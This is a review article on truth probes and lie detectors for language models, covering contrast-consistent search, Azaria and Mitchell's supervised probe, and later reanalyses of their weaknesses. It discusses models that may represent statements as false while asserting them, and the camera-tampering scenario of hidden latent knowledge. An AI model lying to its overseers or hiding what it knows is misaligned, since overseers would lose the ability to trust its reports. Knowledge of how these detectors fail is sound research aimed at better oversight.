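# Outside critiques of truth probes and lie detectors for language models

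## The probes and what their authors claimed

A truth probe is a small classifier that reads the internal computations of a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) and estimates whether a statement is true, or whether the model represents it as true. Interest in truth probes rose at the end of 2022, when Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for training such a probe without true/false labels. Within months, Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, presented a probe trained on labelled sentences. Both papers drew attention because a reliable truth probe could serve as a lie detector, flagging statements that a model makes while representing them as false. Outside researchers criticised both methods.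 They repeated the experiments, changed the wording of the inputs and looked for simpler explanations of the probes' accuracy. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, described this line of work as controversial because some researchers had found that the probes fail to generalise in basic ways.

The original results come from models released between 2019 and 2023, which are far weaker than current ones. Work on finding truth without labels has continued with *Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues including Burns, and *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026). But most of the criticism concerns the early probes, and it is hard to judge without knowing how they work and what their authors said about them.

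### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. The two models that Azaria and Mitchell studied have 32 layers each, and each activation holds 4,096 numbers, none of which has an obvious meaning on its own.

A probe is a separate classifier that takes activations as input and predicts some property of the text, such as its sentiment or whether a word is a noun. Training the probe doesn't change the language model. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the simplest kind, the linear probe, in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* to study what the middle layers of a neural network contribute. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and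 turns the sum into a prediction. Its weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the prediction depends only on how far an activation lies along that direction, so researchers often call a linear truth probe a "truth direction".

A supervised probe learns from examples that people have labelled, in this case as true or false. An unsupervised probe has no labels, so its designers must specify some structure that the property they want should have, then search the activations for that structure.

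A probe's high accuracy on new examples shows that the property can be decoded from the model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, repeats the common caveat that this alone does not show that the model relies on the information in its own decisions. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, noted another limitation, that the researcher has to define the property in advance. This is a minor problem for parts of speech but a major one for truth, because the criteria "true", "widely believed" and "likely to appear in print" would give the same labels to most sentences a researcher would think to include in a dataset.

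### Why not ask the model?

The obvious alternative to a probe is to ask the model directly. Burns and colleagues argued that common training methods make the answers unreliable. A model trained to imitate human text may repeat human misconceptions, and one trained to produce text that human raters like may make errors that the raters cannot detect. Both problems come from the training objective, so a more capable model would not fix them. In a talk, *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, a Google DeepMind researcher similarly said that developers train models for performance without fully understanding how the models achieve it, and would like an independent check on the models' explanations.

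*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center, describes a more general form of the problem. It imagines a model that predicts what cameras will show. Some plans lead to good camera images because the outcome is good, and others because they involve tampering with the cameras. The model's internal state may distinguish the two cases even though its predicted images look alike. Latent knowledge is information like this, which a model holds but which may not appear in its outputs. Christiano, Cotra and Xu wanted a solution that would hold in the worst case, whereas Burns and colleagues treated the problem as an empirical one on which some progress is possible with current models.

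Azaria and Mitchell were concerned with the false statements that language models confidently produce. They observed that a model generates text one token at a time and cannot take a token back. Once it has written "Pluto is the smallest", few correct continuations remain, and GPT-4 falsely continued the phrase with "dwarf planet in the solar system". A model may therefore produce a false sentence even when it contains the correct information.

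These probes work only if the activations encode truth in a form that a small classifier can read. Both papers give much the same argument that they do. A correction is more likely to follow "The sun orbits the Earth" than "The Earth orbits the sun", so keeping track of truth should improve a model's predictions. The argument is plausible, but it applies to any feature that helps predict text. In a forum post that accompanied his paper, Burns guessed that the language models of the time represented roughly what a human would say is true, and nothing beyond that.

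### Contrast-consistent search, step by step

CCS starts with questions that have two mutually exclusive answers, such as "Are cats mammals?", and completes each question once with "Yes" and once with "No". The two texts form a contrast pair, and exactly one of them is true. A film review followed by "positive" or "negative" works the same way. Building a pair doesn't require knowing which text is true.

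The language model reads each half separately, and CCS records the activation of the last token, normally in the last layer. The two activations differ mainly because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one text is true and the other false. CCS tries to remove the first difference and keep the second by normalising the two halves separately. It computes the average activation of all the "Yes" halves in the dataset and subtracts it from each of them, then does the same for the "No" halves with their own average. Suppose one of the numbers in the activation averages 3 across the "Yes" halves and −3 across the "No" halves. After the subtraction, both groups average 0, and the remaining values show how each text differs from the average text with the same ending. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), a later attempt to improve this step, describes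 it as removing the most salient feature of the pair differences, and states the assumption CCS then relies on, that the next most salient feature is the knowledge being sought.

Next comes the probe, which computes

p = σ(θ · x + b)

where x is the normalised activation, θ the list of weights, b a constant, and σ the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Applied to the "Yes" half the probe gives p⁺, and applied to the "No" half it gives p⁻. Each of these is meant to be the probability that the text in question is true.

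Training adjusts θ and b to make a quantity known as the loss as small as possible. For one contrast pair the loss is the sum of two terms:

consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The consistency loss penalises the probe when p⁺ and p⁻ do not sum to 1, as the probabilities of two opposite answers must. A probe could reduce this loss to zero by outputting 0.5 for everything, which would be useless. The confidence loss rules this out because it is small only when p⁺ or p⁻ is close to 0. Using only the confidence loss would also fail, since a probe could minimise it by outputting 0 for everything. CCS minimises the sum of the two losses, averaged over all pairs.

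If the probe outputs 0.9 for the "Yes" half and 0.2 for the "No" half, the consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. A probe that ignores its input and always outputs the same number p has a loss of (2p − 1)² + p² = 5p² − 4p + 1, which reaches its minimum of 0.20 at p = 0.4. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, used 0.20 as a baseline, because a probe whose loss on new questions is higher does worse by the method's own measure than one that always outputs 0.4.

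To answer a question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, two estimates of the same probability. In the example this gives (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85, which is above 0.5, so the answer would seem to be "Yes".

The outputs 0.2 and 0.9 have the same loss as 0.9 and 0.2, so training doesn't determine whether high values mark the true half of each pair or the false half. Burns and colleagues dealt with this by scoring the predictions both ways on the test set and keeping the higher accuracy. This choice takes one bit of information from the labels, although the method's main attraction is that it needs none, and it guarantees that no probe can score below 50%. The paper also describes a way to make the choice without labels. If two statements fall on opposite sides of the probe, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" produces a false statement, and the side on which that statement falls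 is the false side. Burns and colleagues offered this as a possibility in principle and did not use it in their evaluations.

### What Burns and colleagues reported

The experiments covered six models and ten datasets. RoBERTa and DeBERTa read a whole text at once and fill in gaps. T5, UnifiedQA and T0 have one part that reads and another that writes. GPT-J is autoregressive, meaning it generates text from left to right, as current chatbots do. The datasets covered sentiment in film and product reviews, the topics of news items and encyclopedia entries, inference from one text to another, story completion, yes-no questions and physical common sense. Each dataset supplied 1,000 examples (500 for the smallest), split equally between the two answers and phrased in about nine ways. Training used 60% of the examples, and testing used the rest.

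They compared CCS with each model's zero-shot answers, which it gives without any worked examples in its prompt. They calibrated these answers by shifting the threshold until the two possible words came out equally often, because models often favour one of them. For an upper bound, they trained a supervised linear probe on the same activations. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over datasets and phrasings.

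| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Supervised linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Mean of these five | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |
| T0 (not in the mean) | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 |

The mean excludes T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. The four-point gain given in the abstract is an average, and the gain varied widely between models. T5 gained almost 13 points, while the other four models gained a little under two on average, and one of them, RoBERTa, lost two. The supervised probe scored more than 12 points above CCS, so the unsupervised method closed about a quarter of the gap between the models' own answers and the ceiling. CCS accuracy varied less with the phrasing of the question, with a standard deviation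 of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for the calibrated answers. A much simpler method in the same paper, PCA on contrast pairs, classifies by the direction of greatest variance in the differences between the two halves of each pair. It averaged 70.1%, and critics soon pointed out that such baselines do nearly as well as CCS.

CCS did poorly on GPT-J. Its 61.7% accuracy beat the model's zero-shot answers, but those were close to guessing, and 61.7% is low for a test in which the sign choice rules out scores below 50%. The supervised probe reached 78.1% on the same activations, so they held much relevant information that CCS did not find. Burns acknowledged in his forum post that the method seemed less consistent on autoregressive models, and that the authors did not understand the reasons well and had not tried hard to fix the problem. This matters more now because the models people would most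 like to check for lies are autoregressive.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" aimed mainly to find what a model represents as true even when its outputs are false, rather than to improve accuracy. To test its method, CCS, it placed a misleading prefix before each question, made up of questions with absurd answers, such as 42 for the square root of banana. UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is the paper's most striking result, but the evidence for it is narrow. The prefix had little effect on the other models' zero-shot accuracy, and raised GPT-J's by three points. CCS held up when it used activations from UnifiedQA's encoder, which reads the text, but with activations from the decoder, which writes the answer, its accuracy dropped from 81.0% to 73.5%. A prefix with correct answers had a similar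 effect to the misleading one, so the zero-shot drop may come from the strangeness of the input and have little to do with the model imitating false answers.

A test on product reviews gave better evidence that CCS does more than repeat the model's outputs. The test used a version of DeBERTa whose output at the last token should carry little information about the answer. A zero-shot method adapted to this setting reached 71.6% accuracy, and CCS reached 93.7%.

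*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* also tested probes on datasets they were not trained on, with different questions and sometimes different answer words. Transfer worked well on most datasets. A probe trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across tasks, slightly more than probes trained and tested on the same task. The paper concluded from this that models may have a task-independent representation of truth, and that CCS may approximately find it. It normalised each dataset's activations separately, so the probes never had to handle an unfamiliar average.

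"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision", which introduced CCS, lists its own limitations. CCS works only if the model can judge whether a statement is true and does so while reading it, and Burns et al. did not know when these conditions hold. They had not tested CCS on a model that was actively lying, because they knew of no suitable set-up, and they suggested lie detection as a good stress test for others to try.

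### The few-features hypothesis

The forum post *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (Burns, 2022) is more cautious than the paper about existing models but goes further about future ones. Burns wrote that the results do not show that existing models have beliefs in a very meaningful sense, or that anyone could tell such beliefs apart from what a human would say. He was interested in future models that know things no human knows. People cannot label statements they cannot check, which limits supervised methods, but for an unsupervised method a superhuman model need not be a fundamentally different case.

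But such a model would presumably also represent what a human would say, and this too is consistent under negation, because people who would call a statement true would call its negation false. CCS might therefore find the human view instead of the model's own. Burns answered with a series of hypotheses about a future model, which he called GPT-n. He expected it to represent only a small number of "truth-like" features in a consistent way. Representing whether a statement is true, and whether people think it is true, would help the model predict text, but representing whether Bill Gates in particular thinks so would not, unless the prompt brought him up. A modified CCS could then list the candidates by finding one, searching for another uncorrelated with it, and so on. If the model's own belief is among them, picking it out takes only a little extra information. Burns usually imagined one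 to three bits, enough to choose among two to eight candidates, and thought that even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would probably make little difference.

Burns also suggested where the remaining bits of information might come from. On questions too hard for any human, the feature for human opinion should stay near 50%, while the feature for the model's own belief should give a confident answer. He presented this as a rough sketch and expected some of it to be wrong. The argument depends on only a few directions passing the consistency test. If many pass, the extra information needed is no longer small.

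### Azaria and Mitchell's supervised probe

Azaria and Mitchell started with a dataset of 6,084 simple declarative sentences, labeled true or false, on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For the first five topics, they filled in sentence templates from tables of facts. Hydrogen's row, for example, gives "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1". To make a false sentence, they used the value from another row, such as 34. For the scientific facts, they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and then for the opposite of each, and had two people check the results.

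The probe, which they named SAPLMA, is a small neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. It is nonlinear, so it can combine the numbers in an activation in more complicated ways than a weighted sum. They applied it to five layers each of OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, two Meta models with about seven billion parameters each. They trained the network on five topics and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for every topic. They did this to keep the probe from learning what true sentences about a particular topic, such as cities, look like, so that it could succeed only by using something common to true sentences in general.

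On OPT-6.7b, the best layer was the 20th, which averaged 71% accuracy, with 81% on cities and companies, 62% on chemical elements and 61% on animals. On Llama 2-7b, the middle layer did best, averaging 83% and ranging from 69% on elements to 92% on cities. The abstract gives these two averages, each from the layer with the highest test accuracy. The weakest layers averaged 64% on OPT-6.7b and 71% on Llama 2-7b. A classifier with the same design reached 54% when given sentence representations from the older model BERT, as did prompting OPT-6.7b with a few labelled examples. The authors conjectured that accuracy varied by topic because of the models' training data, which probably contain more about cities than about elements.

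The probe did less well in a test closer to practical use. OPT-6.7b wrote 245 factual sentences of its own, which three people then checked. Accuracy at the best layer was only 64%, mainly because the probe called about 70% of the sentences true when just under half were. It was better at ranking the sentences, scoring a random true sentence above a random false one about 76% of the time. With a stricter threshold, set using 30% of the labelled sentences, accuracy on the rest rose to 71%. A user without such labels would not have known where to set the threshold.

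Azaria and Mitchell considered their probe more practical than CCS, which needs each statement rewritten as a question and needs training data on the same topic as the test. They also pointed out that their probe beat zero-shot prompting by nearly 20 points, while CCS beat it by only four. The comparison is unfair because zero-shot accuracy never exceeded 52% in their tests but averaged 67% in the CCS paper.

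The title of their paper also claims more than the experiments show. No experiment has a model say one thing while representing another. The model either reads a sentence someone else wrote or writes the continuation it finds most probable, and an error in that continuation need not be a lie. The sentences were also very uniform. In a separate list of examples illustrating the probe, only two sentences contain a plain "not" (one is "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress"), and both are false. The probe gave both a low score, but a probe that reacted to the word "not" would have done the same, and outside tests later found that such probes fail on negation.

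### The claims at stake

The two papers and the forum post make several separate claims, and evidence against one of them may leave the others standing:

1. A probe trained without labels can tell true answers from false ones well above chance, and about four points more accurately than the model's own calibrated answers.
2. CCS succeeds because its loss looks for consistency under negation, a property that few features other than truth share.
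3. The direction that CCS finds is not specific to one task or wording, so a probe trained on one dataset works on others.
4. The probe does not merely repeat the model's outputs, and stays accurate when a prompt leads those outputs astray.
5. A model holds only a few truth-like features, and a few bits of extra information are enough to pick out its beliefs among them.
6. A supervised probe can recognise true sentences on topics that were absent from its training, including sentences that the model itself wrote.
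7. What such a probe reads is the model's own belief, and it can therefore show when the model is lying. Azaria and Mitchell put this claim in their title, while Burns and colleagues only hoped for it, and neither team tested it on a model that lies.

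## Reanalyses of the original CCS results

The first outside checks of CCS used no new models or datasets. From December 2022 onwards, researchers reread the tables in the original paper, reran its code and added comparisons that the paper lacked. They mostly accepted that CCS answers many questions correctly, but doubted that it does so by exploiting the logical consistency of truth. They also doubted that a model has only a few directions that could be mistaken for truth.

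### What the paper's own tables showed

The misleading prefix was the paper's most direct test of whether CCS can find knowledge that a model's outputs fail to report. An early reader objected in a blog post of December 2022 that the prefix had seriously misled only one of the six models. An appendix to the paper by Burns and colleagues gives the accuracies, in percent:

| Model | Zero-shot, no prefix | Zero-shot, prefix | CCS, no prefix | CCS, prefix |
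|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 65.6 | 62.1 | 62.2 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 75.5 | 78.5 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 59.2 | 61.7 | 61.2 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 56.0 | 71.5 | 73.2 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 70.9 | 82.1 | 83.8 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 88.2 | 77.6 | 75.0 |

UnifiedQA was therefore the only model on which the experiment could test whether CCS stays accurate when the outputs are wrong. On DeBERTa, the prefix lowered the accuracy of CCS by 3.1 points and that of the zero-shot answers by only 0.8. To see how the prefix affected UnifiedQA, Burns and colleagues looked at the tokens the model rated most probable after a film review. Without the prefix, the top two were "positive" and "negative". With it, many of the top tokens were numbers, like some of the absurd answers in the prefix. They took this as some evidence that the model was imitating false text, but the result is equally consistent with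 the strange input simply disrupting the model's predictions.

The same reader asked whether normalisation removes the difference between "Yes" and "No". Subtracting the average removes it completely only if the activations mark the ending in the same way every time. Suppose one number in the activation is +1 for texts ending in "Yes" and −1 for texts ending in "No", but has the wrong sign in a random 1% of texts. The "Yes" texts then average 0.98. After the subtraction, 99% of them have the value 0.02 and the rest −1.98, while the "No" texts have −0.02 and 1.98. The common values are tiny, but their sign still differs between the two endings. A probe with a large enough weight on this number would output nearly 1 for almost every "Yes" half and nearly 0 for almost every "No" half. Its average loss would be about 0.03, although it would answer "Yes" to nearly every question.

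On a dataset with equal numbers of the two answers, such a probe would score about 50%, so the accuracies in the paper suggest that CCS rarely found one. Burns replied by email that the method seems to work in practice and doesn't seem to find odd features of this kind, and the reader accepted this. The answer is less reassuring for RoBERTa and GPT-J, because their average accuracies of about 62% could include failures on individual datasets.

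### How much the CCS loss contributes

The tables also bear on why CCS works, because they compare it with two simpler methods that Burns and colleagues tried on the same contrast pairs without the CCS loss. One was PCA. The other, bimodal salience search, looks for a direction along which the pair differences form two tight groups, by minimizing the variance within the groups relative to the total variance. In the first version of the paper, CCS averaged 71.2%, the bimodal search 69.8% and PCA 69.2%. The revised version gives 70.2% for the bimodal search and 70.1% for PCA.

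Emmons pointed out in May 2023 that the simpler methods reach 97 to 98% of CCS's accuracy, and argued that nearly all of CCS's performance comes from the contrast pairs. *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, the Google DeepMind paper, cites this observation and reports largely consistent results from its own experiments.

The percentage makes the methods look closer than they are, because guessing scores 50%. CCS gained 4.0 points over the calibrated zero-shot answers, while PCA gained only 2.0, or 2.9 in the revised figures. PCA also did badly on T0, which the averages exclude. It scored 58.9% there in the first version, against 77.6% for CCS. But the bimodal search reached 76.7% on T0, so a method without the CCS loss could avoid that failure.

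Emmons suggested that even the remaining gap might have a trivial cause. CCS can shift its threshold by learning the constant b, whereas PCA and the bimodal search used a fixed threshold of zero. AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, doesn't depend on a threshold, so comparing the methods by AUROC would remove this advantage.

PCA and CCS may also do similar things mathematically. Take any direction, and let s⁺ and s⁻ be the positions of the two halves of a pair along it. Normalisation makes both average zero over the dataset, so the variance that PCA maximises is

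Var(s⁺ − s⁻) = E[(s⁺)²] + E[(s⁻)²] − 2E[s⁺s⁻]

where E stands for the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when both halves lie far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the variance when the halves have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. Emmons credited this decomposition to Nora Belrose, another researcher working on CCS. It means that the success of PCA doesn't show consistency to be irrelevant, since PCA rewards a form of it too. But it does make the particular CCS loss look dispensable. Schouten and Bloem (2025) later rewrote CCS as an eigenproblem, the kind of matrix problem that also underlies PCA. They could then solve for the directions with a formula instead of a training process, and obtained performance similar to that of CCS.

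CCS can work with very little data, which is further evidence that the contrast pairs are important. Burns and colleagues found that it sometimes does well after training on a single pair, although the results varied greatly between datasets. One pair barely constrains a probe with a thousand or more weights, since any direction that separates the two texts will do. If the resulting probe still works on other questions, truth must account for much of the difference between the two texts. Burns and colleagues similarly concluded that truth is a salient feature, meaning that the activations vary strongly along it. Emmons mainly disagreed with the common explanation of CCS, which attributed its success to the loss.

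CCS and PCA could have similar average accuracy but fail on different questions, so *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* compared their individual predictions. If two methods are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently, they agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of questions. CCS and PCA agreed more often than independent errors would predict. The DeepMind researchers concluded that CCS was not exploiting the consistency of knowledge, and expected their other results to apply to methods based on different principles. High agreement alone does not fully support these conclusions, because two methods that both find truth would also share errors wherever the model's representation is wrong. Still, if a method based only on variance gives much the same answers, there is little reason to think the CCS loss is especially good at identifying truth. On Chinchilla, a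 DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, PCA also varied less than CCS between random starting points.

Burns and colleagues had also balanced every dataset between the two answers, which required labels, and both methods depended on this balance. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, a forum post from August 2023, reported that unbalanced training data can impair CCS and other methods based on contrast pairs, and questioned whether CCS is truly unsupervised.

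Normalisation, which subtracts the average activation of the "Yes" texts from each of them, is one possible explanation. Suppose that an activation contains +1 for a true text and −1 for a false one. If "Yes" is correct for half the questions, the "Yes" texts average 0 and the subtraction changes nothing. If "Yes" is correct for 90%, they average 0.8, so the true ones end up at 0.2 and the false ones at −1.8. The variance is then 0.36 instead of 1, so another feature can more easily become the largest remaining difference. If no human can answer the questions, nobody can balance them in advance.

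### Rerunning the code

Roger's *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, published in March 2023, is the most thorough of the early reanalyses. Roger used a modified version of the released code and warned that both public copies of the original code contained major bugs. He did not describe the bugs or say whether they affected the published numbers. His version differed relatively little from the original and still produced accurate probes, so the basic result does not depend on the bugs.

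He studied UnifiedQA, on which CCS had worked best, and GPT-J, which he considered closest to the models he cared about. For each model, he kept only the datasets on which a supervised linear probe reached at least 90% accuracy, and he repeated every experiment with ten random seeds. His results therefore exclude datasets on which even training with labels does not produce a good probe. Burns responded point by point in the comments and agreed with most of his findings.

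Roger's first result supported CCS. He trained one probe on all the datasets that a model could solve, and it was not significantly less accurate than separate probes for each dataset, which the original paper usually used. On UnifiedQA, the shared probe averaged about 92% accuracy. CCS therefore does not just pick up a different accidental cue in each dataset. Roger added, and Burns agreed, that nobody yet knew whether the shared feature corresponds to the model's beliefs.

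### The random-probe baseline

Roger next measured the accuracy of untrained probes with random weights, which the paper had not done. On some of the easier datasets, these probes averaged 75%.

The sign choice explains why random probes can beat 50%, but it explains only a small part of their 75% average accuracy. On 400 test questions, the usual number in the paper, a probe unrelated to the answers would typically score about two points above or below 50% by luck, so keeping the better of the two labellings would give it about 52%. Random directions can average 75% only if they carry information about the answer, which requires true and false texts to differ so strongly that the difference shows up in almost any direction.

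Roger concluded that future work should compare its probes with random probes rather than with guessing. Burns accepted this and said the result was further evidence that accurate directions can be very salient. It did not surprise him for UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, or for datasets as easy as film reviews. He doubted that it would hold for most models and datasets, and recalled an earlier check in one narrow setting where random probes had scored close to 50%.

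Roger described CCS as better than random, but not by a huge margin, and Burns also objected to this description. Going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts errors fivefold, from 25% to 5%. Burns was right that this is a large gain on the easy datasets, and Roger's own data showed CCS scoring above what lucky random probes would achieve. The 75% for random directions comes from a few easy datasets on which CCS scores far higher, while the paper's overall CCS average of 71.2% includes many hard ones, so comparing the two figures does not show that CCS does worse than random directions.

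The random baseline on the hard datasets is the more important unknown, because CCS is least impressive there. The revised version of the paper doesn't include one. *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* adopted Roger's proposal and used random probes as the baseline in its experiments.

### Twenty directions that all seem to find truth

Burns had hoped that a model would hold only a few truth-like features, so that a few bits of information could single out its beliefs. Roger tested how many truth-like directions there are using recursive CCS, a procedure suggested by Belrose. It trains a series of CCS probes, each with a direction orthogonal (at right angles) to all the earlier ones. Over 20 rounds on the combined datasets, average accuracy fell only slightly, especially on UnifiedQA, where the first drop was from 92% to 91%.

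Roger concluded that at least 20 directions are candidates for the model's beliefs, and that choosing among them takes far more information than Burns had assumed. In an earlier experiment that Roger did not include in the post, combinations of good probes were often good probes too. If each of the 20 directions can be either in or out of the combination, there are 2²⁰ possibilities, or about a million. Identifying one of them takes 20 bits, whereas Burns usually imagined one to three.

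Burns replied that he and his co-authors had never claimed to find a uniquely good direction, and that counting directions was the wrong way to count features. If the true and false texts form two well-separated clusters in a high-dimensional space, many different planes can separate them. The corresponding probes point in different directions but sort the texts in nearly the same way. Burns considered such probes equivalent for his purposes, and said Roger had not shown that there were many functionally different truth-like features.

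Another commenter, Alex Mennen, illustrated this with an example. Suppose that an activation has just two numbers, each a copy of the truth value with a little noise added. True texts then lie near (1, 1) and false texts near (−1, −1). A probe that uses only the first number classifies every text correctly, and so does a probe that uses only the second. Their directions are the horizontal and vertical axes, which are orthogonal, even though both numbers carry the same information. With 20 noisy copies, there would be 20 such probes.

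Roger had also found that ten runs of CCS on a single dataset, each from a different random starting point, give roughly the same direction, at least where CCS's accuracy is high. He measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for orthogonal ones, and noted that values such as 0.4 are already high in spaces with this many dimensions. Two random directions in UnifiedQA's 1,024 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.03 in magnitude. CCS therefore tends to converge on one region of the space, and it finds the other 19 directions only because recursive CCS prevents it from returning to that region.

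The accuracies alone limit how much the 20 probes could have disagreed. Two probes that are each right on 91% of questions must agree on at least 82% of them. Any important difference between them would have to show up on other kinds of questions, such as those most people get wrong, and Roger's datasets were not designed to include these.

### Removing truth with a single direction

In a further experiment, Roger subtracted the average activation of the false texts from that of the true texts and ablated the resulting direction, which means subtracting from each activation the part that lies along it. Both CCS and supervised probes then fell to about 50% accuracy. This seemed at first to conflict with the 20 directions, because recursive CCS removes the direction found by CCS in each round, and doing so barely reduced accuracy.

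Roger inferred that one direction contains all the information about truth that a linear probe can use, and that CCS does not find it. This makes CCS a poor tool for experiments that delete a feature to see how the model's behaviour changes, because most of the information would remain. Burns agreed, and thought that even supervised linear probes were probably unsuitable for this purpose. He suggested using CCS to sort the texts into two groups and taking the difference between the groups' averages, which might find a better direction without labels.

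In Mennen's example, the difference between the averages points along the diagonal from (−1, −1) to (1, 1). Suppose a true text is at (1.1, 0.9) and a false one is at (−0.9, −1.1). Removing the diagonal subtracts the average of a text's two numbers from each number. The true text, whose average is 1, becomes (0.1, −0.1). The false text, whose average is −1, becomes the same point, so no classifier could tell them apart. Removing only the first number leaves 0.9 and −1.1, which are as easy to classify as before.

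Roger had written that the many good directions were not due to redundancy in the data. Mennen objected that Roger's example is plainly redundant, and Roger conceded that he had defined redundancy narrowly. Mennen also disputed that CCS fails at anything here, since its training does not require it to gather all the information about truth, and reading one of the two numbers in the example already gives a perfect score.

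Burns found the experiment encouraging. He wrote that if removing one direction removes everything, there may really be just one truth-like feature in functional terms. But the result would probably look much the same for any two groups of points. Removing the difference between their averages gives the groups the same centre, and a plane can then usually no longer separate them. A third commenter showed this with artificial data unrelated to language models. Roger agreed that the effect was not specific to neural networks, though he pointed to datasets with extreme outliers in which a classifier can still beat 50%.

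The two-number example shows why neither the 20 directions nor the ablation can establish whether a model has only a few truth-like features. Suppose the first number represents whether a statement is true, and the second whether most people believe it. On a dataset where people are always right, the two numbers are equal, so the points look the same as before. Each number gives an accurate probe, and removing the diagonal makes both probes fail. The two probes would give different answers only about popular misconceptions.

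### Low loss on familiar questions only

Roger also tested whether the probes' outputs stay confident and consistent on questions outside the training set, and found that their loss was sometimes higher than the constant probe's 0.20. The probes had overfitted to details of the training examples. On new questions, they often rated both "Yes" and "No" as true, or both as false, with high confidence.

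Such a probe can still choose the right answer. If "Yes" is correct and the probe outputs 0.99 for the "Yes" half and 0.9 for the "No" half, the combined estimate is (0.99 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.545, just above the 0.5 needed to choose "Yes". The loss for this pair is 0.89² + 0.9² ≈ 1.60, eight times that of the constant probe. Roger believed that CCS works because it finds a part of the activation space that contains information about truth, rather than because the directions it finds behave like truth. He recommended more training data or stronger regularisation, a penalty on large weights that limits overfitting. When he removed the small penalty in the original code, the loss on new questions became much worse and accuracy fell somewhat.

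The paper's first figure had given a different impression. It includes a histogram of the probe's outputs for UnifiedQA on COPA, a dataset about causes and effects, with most values close to 0 or 1. Roger learned from the authors that these were training examples. When he plotted the test examples, a bump appeared around 0.5, where the outputs for the two halves contradict each other. Burns promised to correct the caption, and the revised paper states that the histogram shows the unlabelled training split.

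Burns did not think the underlying problem was serious. He saw CCS as a way of sorting examples into two groups without labels. In his view, someone who wanted answers to superhuman questions could include them in the training data, so performance on unseen questions was secondary. He also considered the loss less important than accuracy. Another commenter objected that most papers on unsupervised learning use a test set.

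Burns's reply is reasonable if only accuracy matters, but nobody can measure accuracy on questions beyond human ability. The loss is then one of the few signs that the probe has found something sensible. Burns and colleagues used it themselves to pick the best of ten training runs and to choose between encoder and decoder activations. But a low training loss is a poor guide if the probe reached it by overfitting. The result also weakens the claim that CCS succeeds because truth is consistent, since some accurate CCS probes are inconsistent on new questions.

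### GPT-J and the last tokens

CCS normally reads the activation at the end of the proposed answer. Roger reasoned that a probe that had found truth should still work if a few more words followed the answer. CCS did still work on UnifiedQA. On GPT-J, adding a full stop made no difference, but adding "That's right!" or a request to mark the answer made CCS much less accurate in the last layer.

Reading the activations eight layers earlier made CCS more robust to these additions. Roger tentatively suggested that an autoregressive model uses its last layers to predict the next token and may discard information it doesn't need for that. An answer's truth is relevant to predicting the text immediately after it, but may matter less after a further phrase. UnifiedQA's encoder has to pass a full representation of the text to the decoder, so it is more likely to keep such information through its last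 layer.

However, supervised probes on the last layer of GPT-J still performed well with the added words, and Roger could not explain why. Linear probes could therefore still extract the information, but CCS failed to find it without labels, perhaps because another difference between the two texts had become more prominent. The original paper contains a hint of the same sensitivity, since Burns and colleagues added an end-of-text marker to GPT-J's inputs after preliminary experiments showed that it can make a difference.

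Burns called these results helpful and compared them with his own finding that, under a misleading prefix, middle layers do better than late ones. He wanted more work on autoregressive models. Roger advised against relying on the last layer of these models and recommended UnifiedQA for clean results. Burns would also have used models not trained on question answering, such as the original T5, in case that training makes truth unusually easy to find. If it does, the best CCS results come from a model that is unrepresentative of the others.

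### Does a better score reveal hidden knowledge?

Like the original paper, all these reanalyses scored probes by comparing their answers with the correct ones. The reader who had questioned the misleading prefix pointed out that this is not the same as measuring what a model knows. A probe that reported a model's beliefs perfectly would be marked wrong wherever the model was mistaken. Rerunning the code can reveal missing baselines, overfitting and dependence on wording, but it cannot show whether a probe reads the correct answer, the human answer or the model's belief when all three are the same.

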